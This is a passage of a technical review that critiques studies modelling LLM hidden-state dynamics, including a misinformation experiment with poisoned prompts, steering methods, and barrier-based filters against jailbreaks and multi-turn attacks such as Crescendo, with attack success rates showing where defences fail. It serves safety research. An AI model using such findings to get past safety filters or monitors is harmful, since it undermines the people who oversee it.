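Here $\mu(x)$ is the drift, or expected change from state $x$, and $v$ is a small displacement outside the $k$ directions kept. The leakage $L_k$ is the largest relative effect such a displacement can have on the drift. The paper assumes that $L_k$ is much less than 1 for some $k$ and some $\epsilon$, and concludes that $\mu \approx VV^{\top}\mu$, meaning the drift lies almost entirely within the directions kept.

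The assumption is nearly trivial. The paper's appendix shows that $L_k$ is at most $\epsilon$ times the drift's Lipschitz constant, divided by the drift's smallest length, so a small enough $\epsilon$ makes the leakage arbitrarily small for any 40 directions, even random ones. But the displacements that make up the discarded half of the variance are not small.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the assumption either. If every state moves by the same vector, at right angles to all 40 directions, the leakage is exactly zero, but the projection removes all of the movement.

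The appendix also reports a measured relative size of 0.50 for the part of the sentence-to-sentence changes that the projection loses, and equates this with half the variance. A relative size of 0.50 corresponds to losing a quarter of the variance, since $0.50^2 = 0.25$. Losing half would give $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. On either reading, much of the movement is in directions where the surrogate predicts none.

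Even keeping all the directions of the current hidden state wouldn't fully determine the next one, which depends on the entire token history, as *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) also notes.

### What the regimes add

Carson and Reisizadeh removed parts of the surrogate one at a time and measured one-step prediction on held-out data:

| Version | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Full surrogate | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, no projection | 0.60 |
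| One regime, 40 directions | 0.58 |
| One linear rule, full hidden state | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, constant offsets only | 0.35 |

Elsewhere the paper gives the full surrogate's held-out $R^2$ as 0.68, and it doesn't explain why this differs from 0.74. The regimes raise $R^2$ by about the same amount either way, 0.16 (from 0.58 to 0.74) or 0.17 (from 0.51 to 0.68).

The paper reports no identity baseline, but the last row of the table is a good stand-in. With $M$ set to zero, the surrogate predicts the current state plus a constant, and the identity baseline is the special case where every constant is zero. The identity baseline would therefore probably score no more than about 0.35. The full surrogate's error is 30% to 37% shorter in length than the error at a score of 0.35, depending on which of its two scores is right. That compares well with the 22% reduction that Kayal and Dashti's surrogate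 achieved across layers.

These may not have been fair predictions, because the regime probabilities may have been computed using the state being predicted. The main text defines these probabilities using only the states up to step $t$, but it also says that they come from forward-backward inference. The appendix's formula for that inference uses the whole trajectory, including the state being predicted.

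For example, suppose a coordinate moves up or down by 1 at random at every step. A forecast that uses only past states can't do better than predicting no change, but a surrogate with an "up" regime and a "down" regime will look perfect if it infers the regime from the next state. Four labels carry much less information about a move in 40 dimensions, so using the next state probably can't explain the whole result, but it might explain a fair part of the 0.16. Repeating the test with the forward pass alone would show how much, and would take little compute.

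### Transfer to other tasks and models

Carson and Reisizadeh also fitted surrogates to one model on one task and tested them elsewhere. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer.

| Fitted on | Tested on | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | Llama-2-70B, StrategyQA | 0.65 |
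| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | Phi-3-Medium, TruthfulQA | 0.30 |

Across all the tests, scores were 0.60 to 0.66 when only the task changed and 0.28 to 0.48 when the model family changed.

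The scores for matching conditions, such as 0.73, seem to be training scores. According to the appendix, the fit and the evaluation both used all available trajectories for the given model and task. Part of the drop from 0.73 to 0.65 may therefore be overfitting, which would mean the dynamics carry over between tasks better than the table suggests.

The results across models are harder to interpret. A hidden state has 8,192 numbers in Llama-2-70B and 4,096 in Mistral-7B, so the matrix $V$ from one model can't be applied to the other's hidden states. Each model needs its own 40 directions, and there is no reason to expect the third direction in one to correspond to the third in the other. The paper doesn't explain how the directions were matched, either for these results or for the surrogate fitted to all eight models together.

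The surrogate adds its predicted change to the current state, so it can score well above zero even if the predicted change is useless. The constant-offset version reached 0.35 with almost no dynamics. Scores of 0.28 to 0.48 are therefore weak evidence that different models share the same dynamics. Carson and Reisizadeh write that the surrogate often beats a single linear rule in these harder transfers, but they don't show the comparison.

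### The belief-shift experiment

The experiment closest to safety forecasting concerns misinformation. Carson and Reisizadeh had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT reason about twelve themes, including vaccines, conspiracy theories and financial myths. Some prompts were neutral, and others were "poisoned" with adversarial passages inserted at set points to push the model towards a false claim. The experiment produced about 3,000 trajectories of roughly 50 sentences each.

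After every sentence, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and computed a belief score,

$$b_t = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}.$$

Most belief-score trajectories either stayed near 0 or jumped to near 1. A surrogate with three regimes was fitted to the hidden states, again reduced to 40 dimensions, which held 87% of the variance in this narrower data set. A small neural network converted the reduced states into belief scores. The task was to predict whether the final score would be above 0.5.

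| Method | $R^2$, Llama | Final belief, Llama | $R^2$, Gemma | Final belief, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear rule | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Recurrent network | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Switching surrogate | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The final-belief columns give accuracy. The recurrent network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard small network that carries a memory from one step to the next.

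The paper's text gives different figures for the baselines, with an $R^2$ of about 0.45 for the linear rule and 0.57 to 0.58 for the recurrent network, and baseline accuracies from 0.62 to 0.78. If 0.78 is right, the surrogate's lead on Llama could be as small as 10 points instead of 20.

A bigger problem is that the paper never specifies how much of each trajectory the surrogate was given before it predicted the outcome. If it was given only the first few sentences and then ran on its own predictions, 0.88 would be impressive for a long-range forecast. If it had the true states up to sentence 49, it gave one sentence of warning. If the regime probabilities came from the complete trajectory, it was classifying an outcome that had already happened. The paper's description fits all three cases, so the result doesn't establish that the surrogate can forecast a shift in belief.

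As a rough estimate, in a stationary linear process whose coordinates all behave alike, a one-step $R^2$ of 0.72 falls to $0.72^n$ after $n$ steps, which is 0.19 after five steps and 0.04 after ten. Predicting an outcome 50 sentences away would therefore require something far more persistent than a typical coordinate. A belief regime that the model rarely leaves could be persistent enough, but then the current belief score would also predict the final one quite well without a surrogate.

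That is one of two simple baselines missing from the comparison. The other is predicting the outcome from whether the prompt was poisoned. If, for example, half the trajectories are clean and all of those stay factual, while 80% of the poisoned ones end in affirming the false claim, this baseline would be right 90% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the belief score was used to fit the regimes. The main text describes the factual regime as having belief scores below 0.2 and the misinformation regime as having scores above 0.8, but the appendix describes a fit to the hidden states alone, starting from clusters. If the fit used the thresholds at all, the surrogate had information about the outcome that the linear rule and the recurrent network may not have had.

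Carson and Reisizadeh did run the surrogate freely in a separate simulation. They started from typical low-belief states and, at chosen steps, added displacements estimated from real poisoned trajectories. A statistical test couldn't distinguish the distribution of simulated final scores from the real one. This result is useful for studying how an attack typically unfolds, but they had to supply the attack's timing and strength. Matching the overall distribution also doesn't identify which conversations will go wrong.

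### A follow-up with reasoning models

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) nearly replicated this work in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, but with newer models and a different way of reducing the hidden state. They fitted switching linear systems to sentence-end states from four pairs of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and a counterpart trained to reason at length.

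They argue for using a middle layer rather than the final one, where the hidden state is mostly about the next piece of output. Instead of principal components, they use a trained encoder that puts neighbouring sentences of an answer close together. Principal components fit competitively in some settings, but the trajectories broke up into many short-lived regimes, which is a mild criticism of Carson and Reisizadeh's choice to use them.

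Switching between regimes helped here too, but less, raising $R^2$ by 0.035 to 0.116 over a single linear rule on two maths benchmarks. The regime labels again come from whole trajectories, including the next state, which could inflate the gain. But when Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each trajectory before fitting, the gain turned negative in every case. If the gain had come only from labels that used the next state, it would probably have survived the shuffling, at least in part.

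The total $R^2$ was also lower, at 0.45 to 0.65 for base models and 0.24 to 0.48 for reasoning models. The reasoning model was harder to predict in all six reported comparisons. This is bad for monitoring, because a sentence-level surrogate would have the most time to give a warning during long written reasoning.

Harrasse and colleagues have better evidence that their regimes are meaningful. They had another language model label each sentence with a stage of reasoning. In the smallest model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences about managing uncertainty and 68% of the sentences in which the model checked its own work.

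For a live experiment, where forward-backward probabilities are unavailable, they assigned each state to the regime with the nearest centre instead.

Their PrefixGuard method predicts ahead of time whether an answer will be wrong. The model starts four answers and stops each at a quarter of the token budget. PrefixGuard scores them, partly by how long they have spent in regimes associated with failure, and continues only the best one. On 444 problems that the base models had failed eight times in a row, it beat majority voting in 11 of 12 settings, with an average gain of 4.5 percentage points across all 12.

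The forecast may not account for all of the improvement, because PrefixGuard then generates more answers and picks the final one with a separate score. Harrasse and colleagues don't report how accurately the quarter-way score predicts failure, or whether an ordinary probe on the same states would predict it as well. Still, the experiment does test acting on an unfinished answer, and someone could repeat it with harmful output in place of wrong answers.

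### Fits across tokens

Treating each token as a step gives a surrogate far more data, but final-layer states seem to change almost unpredictably at that scale. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, recorded these states in more than 25,000 reasoning traces from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The cosine between one step and the next averaged about −0.4 in every subject and both model sizes, so each step tended to partly reverse the one before.

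Anderson takes this as a sign that transformer reasoning is inherently oscillatory. There is a simpler explanation. Completely unrelated states would give a cosine of about −0.5, because the state that ends one step also begins the next, with the opposite sign. If each coordinate has a correlation of $r$ with its previous value, and the correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, the expected cosine is

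$$-\frac{1-r}{2}.$$

A cosine of −0.4 then corresponds to $r = 0.2$, so the best linear prediction from the current state would explain only 4% of the variance in the next one.

This estimate concerns variation within a single trace. The $R^2$ of 0.51 for Carson and Reisizadeh's linear rule probably also reflects differences between models and topics, which are easy to predict because they persist from one sentence to the next. It is unclear how much of the 0.51 would remain within a single trace. This matters for safety because a warning depends on changes within one conversation.

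Anderson calls Carson and Reisizadeh's work and similar studies "primarily diagnostic", since they find patterns after the fact, and instead tries to predict the end of a trace directly. A learned map takes the first hidden state and the first step and predicts the last hidden state. On held-out legal questions, a separately trained decoder recovered the right answer from the predicted state 63.6% of the time, about 10 points better than the baselines. The method predicts ahead of time, but it predicts answers to legal questions rather than safety outcomes. It also goes from the first state to the last in one jump, so it can't be rolled out step by step.

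Zhang and colleagues' ReLaX fits a rule from one token to the next. For each response, it applies DMD to its learned dictionary of 50 functions and computes the variance of the eigenvalues' magnitudes. During reinforcement learning, an extra training term rewards higher variance in successful responses.

A 7-billion-parameter maths model averaged 49.1% on six benchmarks when trained with ReLaX, against 37.6% with the ordinary version of the same training method. But ReLaX learns the dictionary in the first training step and then freezes it, while the model keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues judge the method by its benchmark scores, which could improve even if the fitted matrix predicted the next state badly. They note that the eigenvalue measure doesn't correlate strongly with whether an individual response is correct, so it would be a poor way to detect even simple mistakes.

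*HD-NDEs* (2025) uses neural differential equations, in which a neural network supplies the rate of change, to detect hallucinations from last-layer token states. In the simplest version, the starting state determines the whole trajectory. The paper describes this as inadequate because the equation can't take in new information. One alternative feeds the recorded states into the equation as it runs. That helps a detector, but a forecaster would have to predict those later states.

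*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) explicitly aims to warn of harm before it occurs. It replaces the exact state, which includes a growing cache, with an incomplete latent state of fixed size. It also assumes that the model always chooses the most likely token, so a warning applies to only one of the continuations a deployed model might write.

Even without sampling, better fitting can't remove the limit on how far ahead a surrogate can forecast. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to a prompt's embedding and let the model generate deterministically from each version. The trajectories stayed within a bounded region but moved apart in sudden jumps, presumably when a small difference changed which token was chosen. Jaca et al. interpret this as chaos, in which small differences grow on average by a factor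 of $e^{\lambda}$ per step for some positive $\lambda$. A surrogate's starting error would grow in the same way, so making it ten times smaller would extend a usable forecast by only about $2.3/\lambda$ tokens.

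## Tests that perturb the hidden state

Researchers can also test a surrogate by making small, deliberate changes to a hidden state, much as Jaca and colleagues did to a prompt. A surrogate may fit recorded states perfectly and still mispredict what happens when someone alters one.

Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state, $a$ and $b$, are equal in every recording, and the next safety score always equals $a$. DMD uses the pseudo-inverse, which weights the two coordinates equally, so it predicts $0.5a + 0.5b$. This is exactly right for every recorded state. But adding 1 to either coordinate alone raises the predicted score by 0.5, while the real score rises by 1 if the coordinate is $a$ and doesn't change if it is $b$. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because $a$ and $b$ would be equal in those too.

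Steering adds vectors to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. This moves the states away from the recorded trajectories, and unusual prompts from attackers may do the same.

### Injections in GPT-2

Nettasinghe and Joseph ran the most direct test of this kind, on three sizes of the 2019 model family GPT-2. They used ten binary text-classification tasks, including toxicity, hate speech, irony and sentiment. For each task and layer $k$, they took the difference between the average last-token states of the two classes and scaled it to length 1 to get a concept direction $v_k$. They then added a small multiple of $v_k$ before layer $k$, and the surrogate had to predict how far the final state moved along the concept direction.

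The frozen-context map, $x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k; p)$, holds every position except the last at its values for prompt $p$. This adds no error within a single pass through the model, because changing the last token's vector can't affect earlier positions. It matters at the next token, which does attend to the changed vector, but the surrogate doesn't cover that step.

Differentiating the map gives a Jacobian $A_k(p)$ for each layer and prompt. The surrogate's 32 directions at each layer are the columns of a matrix $P_k$. Besides $v_k$ itself, they are directions in which earlier injections tend to arrive, estimated from averages over prompts. The predicted gain of an injection before layer $k$ is then

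$$g_k = C\,\bar A_{L-1}\cdots\bar A_{k+1}\,\bar B_k, \qquad \bar A_j = P_{j+1}^{\top}A_jP_j, \qquad \bar B_k = P_{k+1}^{\top}A_kv_k.$$

Here $\bar B_k$ is the injected vector after it has passed through layer $k$, expressed in 32 coordinates. The matrices $\bar A_j$ propagate it through the remaining layers, and $C$ gives the resulting movement along the final concept direction.

The real gain was measured by adding $0.1v_k$ in one run, subtracting it in another, and dividing the difference between the two final scores by 0.2. Each task then has a predicted and a measured curve of gain over depth. Pearson correlation compares the shapes of the curves, and Spearman correlation compares only how they rank the layers.

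| Model | Layers | Mean Spearman | Mean Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 24 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 36 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

### What the agreement establishes

Part of this agreement is guaranteed. By the chain rule, multiplying the full Jacobians gives the exact derivative of the final score, which predicts the effect of a small enough injection. Ordinary backpropagation computes the same derivative for all layers in one backward pass. Since the linear response to small changes is guaranteed, the finding is that 32 dimensions are enough to predict it.

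Even that result is less surprising than it sounds. For a single prompt, injections at the different layers reach any given depth of GPT-2-large along at most 36 directions, so 32 well-chosen directions could capture nearly all of their effects. But the construction doesn't guarantee that one set of directions, built from averages over 128 prompts, works for prompts in general.

This also suggests another explanation for the scaling result. GPT-2 has only 12 layers, so 32 dimensions should be enough, yet its agreement is the lowest. Its responses may vary more from prompt to prompt. If so, the larger models have more consistent dynamics rather than lower-dimensional ones. Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest that greater width may stabilise the Jacobians, but they don't test this.

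Three models are also too few to establish a scaling law. Spearman agreement rises by 0.04 from the first to the second and by 0.185 from the second to the third, and the trend doesn't hold for every task. The family's fourth and largest model, GPT-2-XL, would have been an obvious next test.

A surrogate whose gains are all twice the true ones would still score a perfect 1 on both the Pearson and Spearman correlations, but it would be wrong about whether a change crosses a safety threshold. The Spearman correlation is especially weak evidence because it is 1 for any two curves that rise steadily with depth, as some of the measured curves almost do. The Pearson correlation of 0.997 is stronger evidence, but both curves are averages over many prompts, with different prompts for prediction and measurement. The test therefore doesn't show how well the surrogate predicts the result for a single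 prompt, which a monitor would have to do.

### Minimum-energy steering

Nettasinghe and Joseph then used the predicted gains to spread an intervention over several layers. If $u_k$ is the amount of $v_k$ added before layer $k$, the surrogate predicts a final shift of $\sum_k g_ku_k$. They define energy as $\sum_k u_k^2$. The cheapest way to reach a target shift $\Delta y$ is to inject in proportion to the gains:

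$$u_k = \frac{\Delta y\; g_k}{\sum_j g_j^2}.$$

In tests on the real GPT-2-large, injecting equally at every layer generally took more energy, often two to five times as much. Injecting only at the last layer often took about ten times as much.

The saving depends on how much the gains vary across layers. If they have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the formula above implies that equal injection requires $1 + (s/m)^2$ times the minimum. A factor of two to five therefore means that the standard deviation is one to two times the mean.

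A fairer baseline would inject in proportion to the true gains, which backpropagation can compute without a surrogate. For small changes, no schedule could use less energy than this one. The result therefore improves on rules of thumb, but it doesn't show that steering needs a reduced model. The experiment also couldn't reveal errors of scale, because the authors adjusted the overall strength on the real model until the concept score shifted by the target amount, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.2. It didn't measure whether the generated text changed.

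### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 32-dimensional test on a newer model, but other work is relevant to parts of it. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* multiplies the exact Jacobians of all layers and computes the effective rank of the product, a measure of how many directions dominate the final response. The effective rank was 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B and about 42 for OLMo 3 7B. It was about 326 for an untrained OLMo, so training produces most of the reduction in rank.

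These figures make a reduction to 32 dimensions look plausible for two of the three models, but a low effective rank doesn't mean the other directions vanish. If the layers multiply one direction by 100 and leave 1,000 others at their original size, the effective rank is only about 2.5. A safety signal could lie in any of those 1,000 directions, and the modeller would still have to include that direction in the surrogate.

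*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) tests whether a layer's Jacobian stays similar from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, where 1 means the dominant directions match perfectly. In the middle layers it was around 0.5, even for prompts about the same concept. Qwen and Llama models showed similar patterns. This fits the idea that one set of directions can serve many prompts, though less well in the middle layers.

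They also used the Jacobians for steering. Their method, A-LQR, linearises each layer around an average trajectory for desirable text. It then uses the linear quadratic regulator, a standard technique from control engineering, to calculate how strongly to steer at each layer, accounting for how each change will affect later layers. The method does this calculation once, in advance, and reuses the result for every prompt and token.

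The most informative comparison is with S-PID, a simpler controller that aims for the same targets but has no model of the dynamics. These are the percentages of toxic continuations:

| Model | No steering | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | 2.32 | 1.12 |

The dynamics model seems to help, but not in every case. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, both controllers could cut Llama-3-8B's toxic outputs from 40% to 3% or 4%. At that level, 86% of the three-word sequences in A-LQR's output were distinct, close to the original model's 88%. S-PID's text had become repetitive, with only 70% distinct. On Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-14B, the two controllers were about equal on this measure at similar levels of toxicity. A-LQR can also make a model worse at other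 tasks. When Skifstad and colleagues used it to steer Qwen-2.5-32B towards truthful answers, the model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 83% to 75%.

They derive a bound on how far the steered state can stray from its target, and it held in their tests. But they estimate the bound's linearisation error from the largest values in a sample, so the estimate may be below the worst case. The bound loosened on Japanese prompts and jailbreaks, although tracking remained stable.

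### Larger changes

Linear predictions become less reliable as injections grow. The injections in GPT-2 had length 0.1, which is 0.1% of a hidden state of length 100. Nettasinghe and Joseph also tried lengths from 0.01 to 0.5 and found high agreement over much of that range. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports a Jacobian error of about 5% for small perturbations, measured one layer at a time. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) predicts a distant layer's response through an intermediate layer. Its errors were smallest for medium-sized perturbations, because very small effects are hard to measure and large ones aren't linear.

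In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B. Noise of 0.01% of the state's length grew through the later layers, in relative terms, wherever they added it. Noise of 1% also grew if they added it early, but if they added it in the middle or late layers, it shrank and the state turned back towards its original path. A linear surrogate can't reproduce this, because it must predict the same relative growth for both sizes.

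Rounding might explain part of the difference. Jaca and colleagues found that the response in the middle of their model was almost exactly proportional to the size of the change, until the change was so small that rounding in 16-bit arithmetic set a minimum response. If Jing and colleagues also used 16-bit arithmetic, rounding errors could account for some of the growth at 0.01%. Jing and colleagues argue that the smooth transition between the two sizes rules out numerical artefacts, but a minimum set by rounding would also produce a smooth transition.

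The model's response to a 1% change matters more for safety steering, which often needs large corrections. A surrogate that predicts the effects of tiny injections well may still predict the effects of large corrections poorly.

### BarrierSteer

Tran and colleagues' BarrierSteer makes large corrections without predicting their downstream effects. It uses a barrier function $b$, an idea from control engineering. Here $b$ is a small neural network meant to output negative values only for unsafe states.

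At each new token, the method takes the change in the layer-20 hidden state since the previous token, $u_0 = h_t - h_{t-1}$, and looks for the closest movement $u$ that satisfies

$$\nabla b(h_t)^{\top}u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0.$$

The steered state is $h_{t-1} + u$. If $u_0$ already satisfies the condition, nothing changes. Otherwise the solution adds just enough of the gradient:

$$u = u_0 - \frac{\nabla b^{\top}u_0 + \alpha b}{\|\nabla b\|^2}\,\nabla b.$$

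A larger $\alpha$ pulls unsafe states back more strongly. With a linear barrier and the default $\alpha = 0.01$, if $b$ was 0.5 at the previous token and the model moves it to −1, the correction sets it to 0.51. If $b$ was −0.5 instead, the correction sets it to −0.49. At this setting, the method mainly stops the state from becoming less safe and barely pulls back a state that is already unsafe.

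The calculation assumes that the controller can move the hidden state in any direction. It can do this to the one vector it overwrites, but the model then computes the next token's state from the bottom layer up instead of continuing from the corrected vector. The correction affects the next state at layer 20 only through the choice of token, so the method checks the barrier again at every token.

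To train the barrier, they used nine attack methods and 320 harmful requests. The test used the same nine methods on 80 new requests, plus an adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, before and after steering:

| Model | Nine known methods | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 |
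| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 |

The near-zero rates therefore apply to familiar kinds of attack. Protection against the adaptive attack ranged from excellent on Llama-2-7B to weak on Gemma-2-9B, where results also varied widely between training runs.

On Qwen2-1.5B, raising the steering strength $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 29% to 77% and lowered the MMLU score from 56% to 38%.

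At the default strength, the corrections had small side effects on most benchmarks, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on school maths problems fell from 25% to 13%. It fell just as far at a tenth of that strength and with three other steering methods, so the cause may be something in the methods' shared set-up rather than the corrections themselves.

Choosing the correction from the barrier's gradient seems to matter. When Tran and colleagues used the same barrier only to decide when to apply a fixed steering vector, the defence was much weaker.

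They prove that, under the assumed dynamics, a state inside the learned safe set stays there and a state outside moves towards it. The result requires a smooth barrier, an accurate one-step approximation and, above all, a barrier that matches what people mean by unsafe text. They acknowledge that it gives no strict worst-case guarantee for what the model writes, and the adaptive attack's success on Gemma-2-9B illustrates this limitation.

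### A barrier over dialogue turns

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, do learn a model of the dynamics, with one step per dialogue turn. They don't use the language model's hidden states. A separate, much smaller model turns each message into a vector, so the method also works with closed models such as GPT-4o. With $u_k$ as the vector for the user's message and $z_k$ as the vector for the reply, they train two neural networks:

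$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k), \qquad z_k = g(x_k, u_k).$$

The state $x_k$ is a learned summary of the conversation so far, and $g$ predicts the reply from it. A third network takes the previous state and the user's new message and computes a score $s(x_{k-1}, u_k)$, the predicted probability of an unsafe reply minus the probability of the most likely safe rating. A filter blocks the message if the score is at least $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is a threshold. The filter acts before the language model answers, so the score forecasts safety one reply ahead.

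The barrier itself is more ambitious. It takes the highest score over every message the user might plausibly send next:

$$\phi_k(x) = \max_{u}\, s(x, u) + \eta.$$

A conversation is safe in this sense only if no next message could produce an unsafe reply. Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation remains safe if $\phi$ is negative now and stays negative after every possible next message.

However, nobody can search all plausible messages, so they assume that the attacks in their data are already the worst possible, both for the current turn and for the next. They then need to check the condition only on those attacks. If an attacker finds a worse message, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds.

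They trained the networks on attacks against GPT-3.5-turbo, using three methods that spread a harmful request over several turns. On GPT-4o, the filter cut these methods' success rates from 57–73% to 4–33%. Looking ahead during training seems to help. Without the training term that scores the next turn, one method's success rate against Llama-3-8B rose from 12% to 25%, though the other two rose by only 3 and 6 points. A stricter comparison would use a classifier that reads the same message vectors without a learned state.

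The filter is also very sensitive to its threshold, $\eta$. On Llama-3-8B, raising $\eta$ from 0 to 0.001 lowered the MMLU score from 65% to 47%, because the filter blocked ordinary exam questions. If both settings used the same trained networks, at least 18% of the questions scored within 0.001 of the threshold, on a scale from −1 to 1.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) independently tested the filter on Llama-3.1-8B, using seven multi-turn attack methods and 120 harmful requests. The attacks' average success rate fell from 74.9% to 50.6%, but results varied greatly between methods. Two methods dropped from 45% and 87% to 7.5% each, while three others still succeeded at least 74% of the time. The share of harmless requests that the model answered fully fell from 93.0% to 87.5%.

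Whether an attack was in the training data doesn't explain the pattern. Hu and colleagues had trained on Crescendo, a method that escalates gradually, but its success rate fell only from 74% to 60%. One of the two methods whose success rate dropped to 7.5% wasn't in their training data.

Miah and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, which let attacks succeed 14.5% of the time on average, so they had a reason to want the filter to look weak. But they measured almost the same proportional drop in Crescendo's success as Hu and colleagues, who found that with $\eta = 0$ the filter cut it by a fifth against Llama-3-8B, from 45% to 36%.

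## Classifying text by comparing two surrogates' errors

Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, take their vectors from a separate model, as Hu and colleagues do, but they use one vector for every token of a finished text. They fit one surrogate to accurate text and another to hallucinated text, meaning fluent text that is false or unsupported. They then label a new text by which surrogate predicts it better.

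### The differential residual score

The method starts from texts that people have already labelled as correct or hallucinated.

1. An embedding model, a network that turns text into vectors, reads each text and produces one vector per token. Wilson and Akrout tried five such models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.
2. They keep the 500 directions in which these vectors vary most. Call the resulting 500 numbers for token $k$ the vector $y_k$.
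3. They append products of a few leading coordinates, up to fourth order, which gives a longer vector $z_k$.
4. They use EDMD to fit a matrix $A_c$ to the correct texts and a matrix $A_h$ to the hallucinated ones.
5. On a new text of $L$ tokens, each matrix predicts every vector from the true one before it.

With $P$ as the matrix that keeps only the first 500 coordinates, the two errors at token $k$ are

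$$\epsilon_{c,k} = \|y_{k+1} - PA_cz_k\|, \qquad \epsilon_{h,k} = \|y_{k+1} - PA_hz_k\|.$$

The differential residual score compares their totals over the text:

$$\Delta\mathcal E = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\epsilon_{h,k}^2\Big)^{1/2} - \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\epsilon_{c,k}^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

A negative score means the hallucination model predicted the text better. The method labels a text as hallucinated if $\Delta\mathcal E$ is below a threshold $\eta$.

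The score equals $\sqrt{L-1}$ times the difference between the two root-mean-square errors, so the classification depends on the text's length unless the threshold $\eta$ is zero. For example, if the difference is −0.1 and $\eta$ is −1, the method flags the text only if it has more than 101 tokens.

The matrices describe how one embedding model's vectors change along a text, so neither is a surrogate of the model that wrote the text. The embedding model computes the vectors from the text alone, so a given text gets the same score whoever wrote it, although Wilson and Akrout describe the vectors as observations of the writer's internal state. The method never runs a rollout, and since it uses only the difference between two errors, it can work even if both surrogates predict badly. They don't report how large either error is.

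For two of the five embedding models, the surrogates may also not be predicting from earlier text alone. Jina-v5-Nano reads text in both directions, and Wilson and Akrout ran Llama-3 through a wrapper that lets each token attend to later ones. The vector for token $k$ may therefore already contain information about token $k+1$. This is fine when classifying a finished text, but a live monitor wouldn't have the later tokens.

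### Hallucination benchmarks

Wilson and Akrout used three benchmarks. They took 10,000 pairs of correct and hallucinated news summaries from HaluEval, fitting on 2,000 and testing on 8,000. WikiBio has 238 short biographies written by GPT-3, with a human label for each sentence. FELM has labelled sentences about science, maths, reasoning, writing and world knowledge. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) in per cent, where chance is 50.

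| Embedding model | HaluEval | WikiBio | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jina-v5-Nano | 80.1 | 65.2 | 63.5 |
| F2LLM | 84.6 | 65.7 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-Embed | 85.2 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Mistral | 94.2 | 69.3 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3 | 99.3 | 65.6 | 68.4 |

The HaluEval result looks much better than ChatGPT's 58.5% accuracy at judging the same kind of summary, which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reported in *HaluEval*. But ChatGPT's only labelled examples were a few demonstrations in its instructions. It could also read the article, whereas Wilson and Akrout's score uses only the summary.

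Whether a summary is hallucinated depends on the article. One example in Li and colleagues' instructions is about a neglected chameleon found in Cardiff. The correct summary reports advice to owners of exotic pets, and the hallucinated one reports that the animal was put down after its owners abandoned it. A reader couldn't tell which summary is correct without the article. A classifier that gets 99.3% right without the article must be using some other difference between the two classes.

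The method is almost certainly distinguishing ChatGPT's prose from journalists'. ChatGPT wrote all the hallucinated summaries, while the correct ones came from the CNN/Daily Mail collection, whose summaries are human-written and average 53 words, according to *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025). Half of these trajectories therefore didn't come from a language model, so they can't reveal a language model's dynamics.

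WikiBio is a cleaner test because GPT-3 wrote every passage. The Llama-3 version scores 65.6% on it, compared with 99.3% on HaluEval summaries of all lengths. Some of the drop may come from fitting on fewer texts (206 passages) and from scoring single sentences, which are shorter. But length is unlikely to explain most of the drop, since the Llama-3 version also scored 99.3% on HaluEval summaries of at least 150 tokens.

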